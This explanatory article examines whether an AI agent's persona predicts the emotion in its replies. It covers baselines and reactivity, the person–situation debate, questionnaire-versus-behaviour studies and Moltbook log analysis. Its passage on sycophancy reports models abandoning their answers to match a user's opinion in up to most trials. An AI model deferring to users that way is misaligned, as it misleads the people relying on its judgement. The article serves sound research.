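# Does an AI agent's persona predict its emotional reactions? Separating persona effects from context effects

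## The question and its terms

Developers often give an AI agent a character. A company may instruct its support agent to be warm and unhurried, and a researcher who simulates a town may make one resident anxious and another calm. When these agents encounter emotional material, such as an angry customer or news of a fire, they write something with emotional content of its own. The question is whether the character predicts what they write. It concerns the agents' text and actions, so it doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. It is hard to answer because the character is only one of the things that shape a reply.

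In an invented example, two agents belong to a social network for AI agents. The first agent's instructions describe a nervous, conscientious character, and the second's describe a calm and rather dry one. Both read a post warning that a breach has exposed every agent's password. The first replies that this is terrifying and asks whether anyone is safe. The second replies that everyone should change their password and get on with the day.

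The profiles may explain the difference, though perhaps less of it than they seem to. The post pushed both replies toward alarm, and it would have done the same to an agent with no profile. The profile's effect may also depend on the post. The nervous agent might write just like the calm one on an ordinary day and differ only when a threat appears. The two agents may also run on different language models with different tendencies. Finally, the difference may be due to chance, since a language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same agent can reply differently to the same post.

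An agent's other work can also influence how it responds. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blog post from January 2026, describes an agent whose owner had it remind the family to pray five times a day. When another agent on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents may post, mused about moving to a new model, this agent replied from an Islamic perspective. The blogger thought the prayer reminders had put the agent into an Islamic frame of mind, at least until its context changed. Anyone who saw only the reply could easily have mistaken the effect of a recent task for a lasting character trait.

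### Agents, stimuli and reactions

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and some means of acting or posting. Its base model is the underlying language model, whatever character the agent plays. (Engineers also use "base model" to mean a model that has not yet had its final training.) *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) varied the character and the base model separately, using thirteen agents that ran on Moltbook for a week. Four agents shared a base model and differed only in the file that described their character. Another four shared the default character file and differed only in base model. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words for a character named Oracle to 261 for one named Explainer. Across the four base models, it ranged from 96 words to 216. One agent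 per condition is weak evidence, and length does not measure emotion, but the gap between base models is large enough to justify holding the base model fixed before attributing any effect to character.

A stimulus is the emotional input an agent encounters: a post, an event, another agent's behaviour. The reaction is the emotional content of what the agent then writes, reports or does. In *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, Hasan and Shahid (2026) treat the post as the stimulus and the comment beneath it as the reaction. Neither has to be text, though. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated small crowds in which the stimulus might be a screaming neighbour, and the reaction included a facial expression and a decision to stroll or flee.

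Durupinar's set-up also shows why persona and situation are hard to separate. About every three seconds, each agent's base model receives a single prompt containing the agent's personality, its current emotional state, notes on its six most recent notable events, and a description of what it can see and hear. The model returns a target emotion, and the agent's state moves halfway toward it. Personality and circumstances therefore both reach the model as text in the same prompt, and each reaction becomes part of the circumstances for the next.

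### What "persona" can mean

A persona is the relatively lasting character that people attribute to an agent. Researchers use the word for several different things, and a result about one may not hold for another.

A stated persona is a description of the agent in a profile, a public biography, or a self-report (the model's answers to questionnaire items about itself). Hasan and Shahid take their persona from biographies. Such descriptions can be wrong, and *MoltNet* (2026), which analyzed about 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, found that agents aligned only weakly with their declared personas and that this alignment weakened further as they interacted.

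A prompted persona is a character or trait profile written into the agent's instructions, where the model reads it. Wilson and colleagues' Oracle has a file that sets its tone as "Cryptic. Calm. Slightly eerie." and bans exclamation marks. Each of Durupinar's personas consists only of five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other unpleasant emotion). Oracle's file mixes temperament with rules of style. This matters for measurement because a ban on exclamation marks could lower an emotion score without changing anything one would call temperament.

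The default character is the one a model plays when no one gives it a persona. A language model first learns to predict text, which lets it play many characters. Further training then teaches it to play one in particular, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". Developers can train in other characters instead. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three openly available models on eleven personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. An agent without a prompted persona therefore still has a character, and an experiment that uses such an agent as its control compares the prompted persona with the Assistant.

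One agent can have all of these at once, and they can conflict. Its public biography may describe a fearless trader, its instructions may be to act cautiously, and its training may make all its replies more polite and cheerful.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

A common way to compare reactions numerically is to score each emotion on three scales, together called VAD. Valence is how pleasant the emotion is, arousal is how activated it is, and dominance is how much control it gives. Hasan and Shahid use scales from 0 to 1, with neutral text at 0.5 on each. Fear is very unpleasant (valence 0.07), highly activated (arousal 0.84) and gives little control (dominance 0.29). Sadness is about as unpleasant (0.12) and gives about as little control (0.25), but its arousal is only 0.35.

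Anger has a valence of 0.15 and an arousal of 0.82, both close to the values for fear. Only dominance, which is 0.72 for anger, clearly distinguishes the two. A study that records only valence and arousal can therefore miss the difference between an agent that panics and one that lashes out, unless it also looks at words or actions. Durupinar's agents have no dominance score, but they choose between an angry and a fearful face.

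The range of a scale also varies between studies. Durupinar's valence and arousal run from −1 to 1, with neutral at 0, and the agents that start a panic begin with a valence of −0.85 and an arousal of 0.85. On that range, Hasan and Shahid's fear would have a valence of about −0.86 and an arousal of about 0.68, so the two panics are similar even though their raw numbers are very different.

### Baseline and reactivity

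An agent's baseline is the emotional level of its output when the input is neutral. Its reactivity is how far the output moves from that baseline for a given stimulus. A persona may change the baseline, the reactivity, both, or neither. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from studies whose results fit more than one of these possibilities.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Four agents share a base model, and raters score the fear in their replies from 0 to 10. Each figure is an average over many replies, to reduce the effect of chance.

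| Agent | Fear after a neutral post | Fear after an alarming post | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompted persona | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Persona A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Persona B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Persona C | 2 | 5 | 3 |

After the alarming post, personas A and B both score 7 for fear, two points above the agent with no prompted persona. Only their replies to the neutral post show how they differ. Persona A writes fearfully about everything, even the weather, and the alarming post raises its fear no more than it raises anyone else's. Persona B shows no unusual fear until something goes wrong. Persona C may have changed the agent's vocabulary and jokes, but it didn't change the agent's fear.

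The scale stops at 10, so an agent with a baseline of 8 can rise by only 2 points and will look unreactive even if its prose becomes frantic. Reactivity also depends on the stimulus. Persona B might react strongly to a threat but barely to an insult, in which case a single reactivity score for B would be misleading.

Psychologists drew the same distinction for people long ago. Gross, Sutton and Ketelaar (1998), in *Relations between Affect and Personality*, called the two possibilities the affect-level view and the affective-reactivity view. Which view fits seems to depend on the trait. Donovan, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationships Between Basic Emotions and the Big Five Personality Traits*, had 203 people rate their emotions before and after watching six film clips. Neuroticism's correlation with anger, on a scale from −1 (perfect inverse relation) through 0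 (no relation) to 1 (perfect relation), fell from 0.27 before the clips to a non-significant 0.10 after them. Agreeableness's correlation with fear rose from a non-significant 0.13 to 0.27.

The second set of figures records the level of emotion after the clips, not the change, so it does not quite measure reactivity. But agreeableness still predicted fear when Donovan and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting fear. They also tested many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so any single correlation deserves some caution.

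The wider literature suggests that neuroticism has both effects. Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, reviewed 31 studies and linked the trait to more frequent negative emotion as well as to stronger reactions and slower recovery. They use "reactivity" more broadly, to cover how easily an emotion starts, how strong it gets and how long it lasts. The change column in the table corresponds only to strength.

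### The person–situation debate

The question draws on an older argument about whether character predicts behaviour at all. *Personality and Assessment* (1968), by the psychologist Walter Mischel, reviewed research on traits and found that their correlations with behaviour rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. Mischel concluded that the idea of broad traits was untenable. The usual ceiling for the correlation between one broad trait and one specific behaviour may be even lower. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 0.20.

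A correlation of 0.20 is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on the trait has roughly a 56 percent chance of being in the upper half on the behaviour, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

Defenders of traits answered that situations do not predict behaviour much better. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on how situations affect behaviour into correlations, and found that these too were around 0.30 to 0.40. Others pointed out that single acts are noisy, and that behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. Most personality researchers now accept that both the person and the situation contribute to behaviour.

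Two later ideas are more useful for understanding agents than the quarrel. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's inconsistency has a stable pattern. For example, someone may, year after year, flare up when a colleague teases them and go quiet when a superior criticises them. Averaging over both situations would hide what is characteristic of that person. Persona B, which reacts strongly to threats but barely to insults, would be such a case.

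In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Each person has a typical level and a spread around it, and *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* describes the average alone as an incomplete indicator of personality. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in people's momentary Big Five states comes from differences between people. The rest, which includes measurement error, is variation within the same person from one moment to the next.

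These figures are a sensible benchmark for agents. A persona that predicts single replies with a correlation of 0.20 does about as well as a human trait usually does, so it would be odd to call that a failure. A correlation of 0.80 would suit a company that wants a dependable support agent, but it should concern a researcher who wants the agent to stand in for a person, because human traits don't usually predict single reactions that well.

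### Why the answer matters

A company might give a tutoring agent a patient, cheerful persona and want to know how it will write to a student in distress. If the persona only shifts the agent's baseline, an afternoon of ordinary conversations will show the company most of what it needs to know. If the persona changes reactivity, those conversations may look fine and still not predict the agent's response to distress, so the company has to test with distressing messages. If it does neither, rewording the persona won't help, and the company should look at the base model and the rest of the agent's context.

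The results of an earlier test may not hold for a different base model either. In Durupinar's simulated crowds, the mix of prompted personalities determined whether an ambiguous alarm set off a panic, but how strongly personality mattered depended on the base model.

People who use agents to simulate human populations face a different risk. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) imagine a city emergency office that tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. The simulation predicts that no wording will work if the persona includes the line "distrusts authorities" and that every wording will work if it doesn't, so the office ends up choosing its message based on the model's guess.

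Harry and Feng go further and offer a proof, under two stated assumptions, that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce the part of behaviour specific to one person in one situation. Their alternative first selects the identity that a situation brings out, such as parent or employee, and then has the model act as that identity. It came closer than fixed personas to the way real people vary between situations, but it did not fully match the real population in either of two tests.

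## Choosing a measure of the persona, and whether it predicts behaviour

Testing whether a persona predicts an agent's reactions requires a measure of the persona. The easiest is a personality questionnaire, which takes minutes and gives a score for each trait. Psychologists have used such questionnaires on people for decades, but language models' answers have mostly been a poor guide to their behaviour. Some of the apparent successes are misleading because answering the questionnaire changed the behaviour it seemed to predict.

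### Four kinds of evidence about a persona

Personality psychologists sort their evidence into self-reports, reports from others, observed behaviour and life records. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) applies this scheme to AI agents. An agent can fill in a questionnaire, and human observers or another language model can rate its conversations. Its logs show what it did, often in far more detail than psychologists can get about a person.

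Agents also have a written profile, which people lack. When a developer puts the profile into the agent's instructions, it is more a cause of the persona than a measurement of it. The investigator knows exactly what the model read, but not whether the model behaves accordingly. A public biography is weaker evidence because the model may not see it when it replies. This is a concern for studies that take their personas from Moltbook biographies.

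Self-reports need more justification. For people, long-term studies provide it by linking Big Five scores to mortality, divorce and occupational attainment, as *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out. We can't assume that a language model's scores also predict its behaviour, because its training data includes a great deal about personality tests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies the transparency of the questions as a weakness. If a question makes clear which trait it measures, a model can produce the answer that fits its persona without behaving that way elsewhere.

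Observers avoid this problem because they judge what the agent wrote to someone else. But their ratings cover only the conversations they see, and human raters are expensive. Past behaviour is closest to what the investigator wants to predict. However, measuring it requires many logs, and the situations in those logs will also have influenced the behaviour.

### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

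Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether self-reported traits predict behaviour. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. All 12 had received the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

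- **Risk-taking.** In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others would bring a penalty.
- **Implicit bias.** The model matched names from different social groups with good or bad attributes. This is a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations.
- **Honesty.** The model answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. One score compared its first confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two statements of confidence.
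- **Sycophancy.** The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score was how often it changed its answer to match.

Han and colleagues used human research to set an expected direction for most pairs of trait and task. For example, more agreeable people tend to conform more. Only about 24 percent of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the expected direction, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. By trait, agreement with the human direction ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness, and was not clearly above chance for any trait. The neuroticism figure is discouraging for the study of emotion, although none of these tasks measured emotion. The largest Qwen model reached 82 percent, the only score for a single model that was clearly above chance.

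Random answers to the questionnaires can't explain the failure. On five of the six traits, models trained to follow instructions gave more stable answers than models without that training, and their traits were related to one another much as they are in people. A stable, humanlike profile is therefore poor evidence that the profile predicts behaviour.

Han and colleagues then prompted the models with personas designed to be agreeable or self-regulated. They used statistical models to test how well the questionnaire answers and the behaviour each predicted whether a persona was present. For the agreeable persona, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the persona's wording. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score therefore multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81. The coefficient for sycophancy was between −0.05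 and 0.32, which multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Similarly, the self-regulated persona clearly raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

Personas can change behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues had three models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Prompting for agreeableness led all three models to cooperate. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), personality traits affected the negotiation scores of every language model but had no significant effect on the scores of human negotiators.

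The wording of the persona may explain part of the disagreement. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. "Agreeable" almost directly implies cooperating in a game, but it's less clear whether an agreeable agent would abandon its answer to a moral dilemma. If wording matters in this way, "panics easily" should change an agent's reply to a threat more reliably than "high in neuroticism" does, but these studies did not test that.

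The kind of behaviour also matters. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed two Gemma models to adopt behaviours they rarely showed. An instruction to use decorative symbols heavily raised that behaviour from 3.2 to 96.5 percent of cases in the smaller model. An instruction to cite sources throughout the answer raised that behaviour only from 3.2 to 8.5 percent, and an instruction about handling missing information had no effect. These were direct instructions, which should be easier to follow than a hint from a character description. An investigator should therefore expect a persona to change the surface style of an agent's replies more easily than its decisions, and should check which of the two an emotion score reflects.

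### Questions about a specific behaviour

Han and colleagues tested self-reports under two conditions that made prediction hard. They used broad traits, which predict specific acts weakly even in people, and the models answered the questionnaires in one conversation and did the tasks in another. The later study by Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, varied both conditions and covered 11 models and four tasks: risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

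As an alternative to the Big Five, they used psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. It holds that the most direct cause of a deliberate act is the intention to do it, which depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Questions based on the theory are about a specific act, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than a broad trait such as caution. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, more than twice the usual upper limit for a broad trait.

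The questions about intentions also described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Each model answered them either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. To make runs of one model differ, Kocielnik and colleagues changed its temperature (how randomly it picks words), its random seed and its general instructions. This gave 27 combinations, or 54 runs with two policies per task. In another version of the experiment, they used 30 character descriptions instead.

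They calculated each correlation across the runs of a single model. A positive correlation means that the model tended to show more of the intended behaviour in runs where it expressed a stronger intention. Comparing runs of one model is closer to the question about personas than comparing different models, because the base model stays the same.

The table shows the results without personas. The last column compares behaviour in the two kinds of session under the same settings.

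| Task | Self-report used | Correlation with behaviour, same session | Correlation with behaviour, separate sessions | Consistency of behaviour between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The theory should apply to honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking because they involve deliberate choices. The same-session correlation averaged 0.40 across these three tasks, which is within the range for people. Implicit bias is different because automatic associations are thought to be outside deliberate control. On that task the correlation was negative, meaning that models made more stereotyped matches when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.

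The Big Five predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Even the most predictive trait for each of the three deliberate tasks correlated at only 0.06 or 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unreliable answers were not the cause, because with character descriptions in the prompt, answers to questions about the same trait agreed with one another about as well as people's answers do.

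This comparison favours the questions about intentions, since they name the behaviour and policy that the model's score depends on. Kocielnik and colleagues made the comparison unequal on purpose, because they wanted to know whether specific questions work better. But a specific question can also act as a suggestion. A model that has just considered a policy of sticking to its own judgement may then follow it.

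### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two explanations for a correlation between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. The first is a common cause, where stable properties of the model, such as those left by its training, shape both. The second is priming by context, where the questionnaire and the model's answers remain in the conversation and influence what it does next. Running the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate sessions removes this priming, so a correlation due only to priming should disappear.

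For sycophancy it did disappear, falling from 0.47 to −0.07. That alone doesn't prove priming, because the models might have answered the questionnaire differently in the new session. But their self-reports were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.59 between sessions, while their behaviour was not. Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the user's opinion after a questionnaire that favoured independent judgement, but they gave in 75 to 100 percent of the time when the questionnaire was no longer in view. A test in a single conversation would have made them look independent-minded.

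Even within one session, sycophancy may not have followed stated intention closely. Kocielnik and colleagues compared pairs of runs that had the same settings but opposite policies, to see whether a larger change in stated intention went with a larger change in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for risk-taking but was −0.02 for sycophancy. It seems the questionnaire could change a model's behaviour even when the strength of the model's answers didn't predict the size of the change.

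A common cause is more plausible for honesty and implicit bias, where both the behaviour and the correlation persisted across sessions. For implicit bias, however, the correlation was negative, so a self-report can carry information about behaviour and still be wrong if taken literally. Stable behaviour does not guarantee a useful self-report either. Risk-taking was about as consistent between sessions as honesty, but stated intentions barely predicted it.

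Models also differed widely around the average of 0.53 for honesty. In separate sessions, three had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. For the other nine, a self-report from one conversation did not predict behaviour in the next.

A persona description, which gives the model the same identity in both sessions, made the self-reports more consistent in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task. But their correlation with behaviour rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models regained a clearly positive correlation, and the correlation weakened in the two that already had one.

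Kocielnik and colleagues warn that agents with custom personas may describe themselves differently without behaving differently, but their correlations don't quite establish this. A correlation near zero means that the self-reports didn't track differences in behaviour, though such differences might still exist. For example, a persona could make an agent much more deferential without the change showing up at all in its questionnaire answers. To find out, researchers would need to compare the agent's behaviour under different personas directly.

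### Asking an agent how it feels

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for a similar disturbance in emotional self-reports. They studied eight fairly small models over 100 ten-turn conversations each. They tracked states such as wellbeing and interest with probes, which measure a model's internal activity and can, for instance, distinguish happy responses from sad ones. After each reply, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, and they read the probe before and after the question.

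The ratings were only weakly related to the reading before the question. Even in the cases with a significant positive relationship, the earlier reading explained an average of only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for the later reading. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where the next ordinary message would have left it. Asking the model about the length of its previous reply caused an equally large shift, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings.

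Martorell and Bianchi left each question out of the conversation that followed, so their experiment can't show how long the disturbance lasts or whether it would affect the next emotional reply. It does give a reason to keep emotional ratings out of any conversation used to measure the agent's reaction.

Larger models may report their states better. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes research by Mazeika and colleagues in which self-reported emotion matched models' choices more closely in more capable models. Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, but they compared models' self-ratings with internal activity and did not test larger models. Neither result shows whether a strong current model's self-rating would predict the emotion in its replies.

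### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the questionnaires fail because they concern human traits, and language models differ from one another in other ways. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times.

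Contreras grouped questions whose answers rose and fell together across models, which gave five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. For comparison, the models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

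The people and the judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was only 0.09. The mismatch is most telling for guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable but their correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could still be chance. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words in a reply.

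For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only a language model as the judge would have thought the questionnaire worked. The difference between the correlations was barely significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple tests, so it needs replication. Even so, researchers studying emotional replies should have people rate at least a sample before relying on a judge model.

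The results concern differences between models, so they don't directly show whether a questionnaire can distinguish two personas on the same model. They do count against using self-reports to choose between models, which Kocielnik and colleagues still thought possible. The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the resulting order of the models was unrelated to their order on the questionnaire.

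More exact questions help a little. Song and colleagues watched models carry out everyday tasks and classified their behaviour in 23 respects, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. They then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their typical behaviour. The models' usual choice matched their most common behaviour in 50.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. The models were therefore wrong about half the time, even though the questions were directly about the behaviour being measured.

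### Past behaviour as the measure

The same study suggests that past behaviour is a better guide, at least to how a model works on tasks. Song and colleagues profiled each model on a tenth of their 86 tasks and compared that profile with profiles built from the remaining tasks. The closest match came from the same model about 80 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues offer a method for finding such regularities in existing logs. They began with 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 models. For each feature of an agent's language or actions, they first estimated and subtracted the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Each feature then had to pass three tests:

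1. The feature must be stable. They split a model's runs on each task into random halves, and the averages from the two halves had to agree closely, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
2. It must be consistent across tasks. Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
3. It must distinguish between models. At least 10 percent of the remaining variation had to lie between models, as opposed to between runs of the same model.

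Of 318 features, 79 passed all three. They formed six broader traits, including how much a model plans and how energetically it writes. These traits were almost unrelated to the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute size, and even extraversion and energetic writing correlated at 0.07.

Zhao and colleagues measured the traits of base models, but an investigator could apply the same tests to personas by holding the base model fixed. If the feature is the amount of fear in a reply, a persona's average should be similar in two random halves of its replies to the same kind of alarming post. A persona that is fearful about fires should also tend to be fearful about data breaches. Replies from different personas should differ more than replies from the same one.

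The second test needs care when applied to emotion, because it would reject the fear score of a persona whose fear varies between situations in a stable pattern, as Mischel and Shoda described in people. An investigator who finds low consistency should therefore look for such a pattern before concluding that the persona has no effect.

*MTI* (2026), which profiles the temperament of AI agents from their behaviour, comes closer to this. One of its scales, also called reactivity, measures how much an agent's output varies when its surroundings change but its task does not. Any change in output can count, so an agent that writes shorter replies under pressure might score as reactive without any change in emotion. A study of emotional reactivity would have to measure emotional change separately.

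### From these tasks to emotional replies

These experiments used card games, moral dilemmas and factual questions, not emotional stimuli. Emotional replies may resemble sycophancy more than implicit bias, because a frightened post, like a user's opinion, can pull the model's response in a particular direction. The experiments did not test this inference. If it is right, a questionnaire given in an earlier conversation will predict little about how an agent reacts, and one given in the same conversation may change the reaction.

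However, developers train models to write in a certain tone, so an agent's usual cheerfulness might be as stable as its implicit biases. In that case, its baseline could be predictable from one session to the next even if its reactivity were not. An investigator could test this by showing an agent the same neutral and alarming posts with and without a questionnaire earlier in the conversation. If only the replies to the alarming posts differed, the questionnaire would have changed the agent's reactivity but not its baseline.

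### Which measure suits which purpose

In an experiment on persona effects, the best measure of the persona is the text in the agent's instructions, because the investigator can change it while keeping the base model and the stimulus the same. A questionnaire is useful only to check that the persona shows up in the model's answers, and it should be given in a separate session. A persona can pass this check without affecting behaviour, as the agreeable personas did in Han and colleagues' study.

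A company that wants to predict how its agent will react should use the agent's past reactions to similar emotional material. It should test the prediction on new conversations, because a score will always appear to predict the replies used to calculate it. If the company mainly cares how the agent comes across to customers, it should have people who haven't seen the agent's profile rate its conversations. A language model can then do most of the rating if its judgements agree with the human raters'.

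Self-reports make sense when the question is how agents describe themselves. They can also be an easy way to predict a specific behaviour, provided someone has shown that the prediction holds for that model and behaviour in separate sessions.

With public logs, the profile may be the only record of the persona. It is still worth using, but a weak relationship between profile and reaction will be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent's character has little influence on its reactions or that the profile describes its character poorly.

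## Comparing persona, post and reply in the logs of an AI social network

An investigator can use public logs to study thousands of agents without running any of them. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, comments appear beneath the posts they answer, and many agents have a public biography. Hasan and Shahid used these three kinds of text to sort agents by whether the emotion in their comments was closer to the emotion in the biography or in the post, a method they call Persona-Stimulus-Reaction (PSR). Among the agents they could classify, the largest group wrote comments that were closer to the post. However, the same result could arise if biographies, posts and comments were unrelated.

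### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and grew quickly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working continuously on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that once an owner connects an agent to Moltbook, the agent downloads a checklist from the site about every 30 minutes and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The site's instructions also advise agents to "be the friend who shows up". All these agents therefore share part of their context, and some of the warmth in their comments may come from that advice rather than from any persona.

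An owner can describe the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this file stays on the owner's side and can't be read from Moltbook. Visitors see only the biography, which is typically a short tagline. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 percent of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18 percent as helpers or assistants. A tagline like "Helpful AI assistant" says very little about temperament, so a biography could fail to predict an agent's reactions even if the private file influenced every one of them.

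### From text to emotion scores

Hasan and Shahid used a crawl of the site that De Marzo and Garcia had collected between January 27 and February 8, 2026. It contained 124,165 agents, 759,997 posts and about 3.08 million comments. They analysed 21,972 of the agents, nearly all the posts and 1,046,971 of the comments. They lost about two thirds of the comments, mostly because the tool that translated them into English hit its usage limit. If they lost more on some days or in some languages, the remaining comments may not be typical.

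They then ran every biography, post and comment through an emotion classifier, SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions*. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for each of 27 emotions and for neutral. Users of the classifier typically keep every label that scores at least 0.5, so one text can have several emotions.

Next, Hasan and Shahid replaced each label with a fixed point on the scales of valence, arousal and dominance. Every text labelled as fear gets the same point, whether the agent is slightly uneasy or terrified. A persona that made an agent's fear more intense would therefore not change the PSR score unless it also changed the label.

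When there are several labels, a weighted average gives their centre, or centroid:

μ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each x is the point for one emotion, and each w is how often that emotion occurs. Because the centroid is an average, it can hide the behaviour an investigator is looking for. If an agent responds to good news with joy and to bad news with sadness, equally often, its centroid is halfway between joy at (0.92, 0.72, 0.70) and sadness at (0.12, 0.35, 0.25), or about (0.52, 0.54, 0.48). That is only 0.05 from neutral, although none of the agent's comments was neutral.

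Because a single average loses information, Hasan and Shahid also fitted Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre, spread and weight. The joyful and sad comments could then form two clusters. But the method assigns an agent to a type by the distances between centroids, so the extra detail has little effect on the classification.

### The five types

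The last step measures the straight-line distances from persona to reaction, from stimulus to reaction, and from persona to stimulus. Each can range from 0 to √3, or about 1.73. A distance is "low" if it falls below a threshold, τ, and "high" otherwise. The pattern of low and high distances determines the type.

| Type | Persona to reaction | Stimulus to reaction | Persona to stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
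| Aligned | Low | Low | Low |
| Persona-consistent | Low | High | Any |
| Stimulus-driven | High | Low | Any |
| Transformative | High | High | Any |
| Conflict-resolving | One is low and the other high | One is low and the other high | High |

Agents without a biography, posts or comments go into a sixth category, "unknown".

Neutral was the most common label in all three kinds of text. Joy, curiosity and approval were moderately common, while anger, fear and disgust were rare. Comments were more emotionally varied than posts. A large share of agents were classified as "unknown", and stimulus-driven was the most common of the other five types.

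It isn't clear what share of agents were stimulus-driven, meaning that their reactions follow the post. Hasan and Shahid write that the model "classifies 39% of emotions" just after they discuss this type. This could mean that 39 percent of agents were stimulus-driven or that 39 percent received any type at all, and the word "emotions" doesn't quite fit either reading. The figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as the stimulus-driven share.

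### A worked example

Suppose that an agent has an optimistic biography and writes a caring comment beneath a fearful post. In Hasan and Shahid's coordinates, optimism is (0.84, 0.52, 0.72), fear is (0.07, 0.84, 0.29) and caring is (0.80, 0.30, 0.55). The distance between persona and reaction is

√(0.04² + 0.22² + 0.17²) = 0.28.

The same calculation gives 0.94 between stimulus and reaction, and also 0.94 between persona and stimulus.

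If the threshold is 0.5, the comment is close to the biography and far from the post, so the agent is persona-consistent. The biography and the post are also far apart, which makes the agent conflict-resolving too, and the definitions include no rule for choosing between the two labels.

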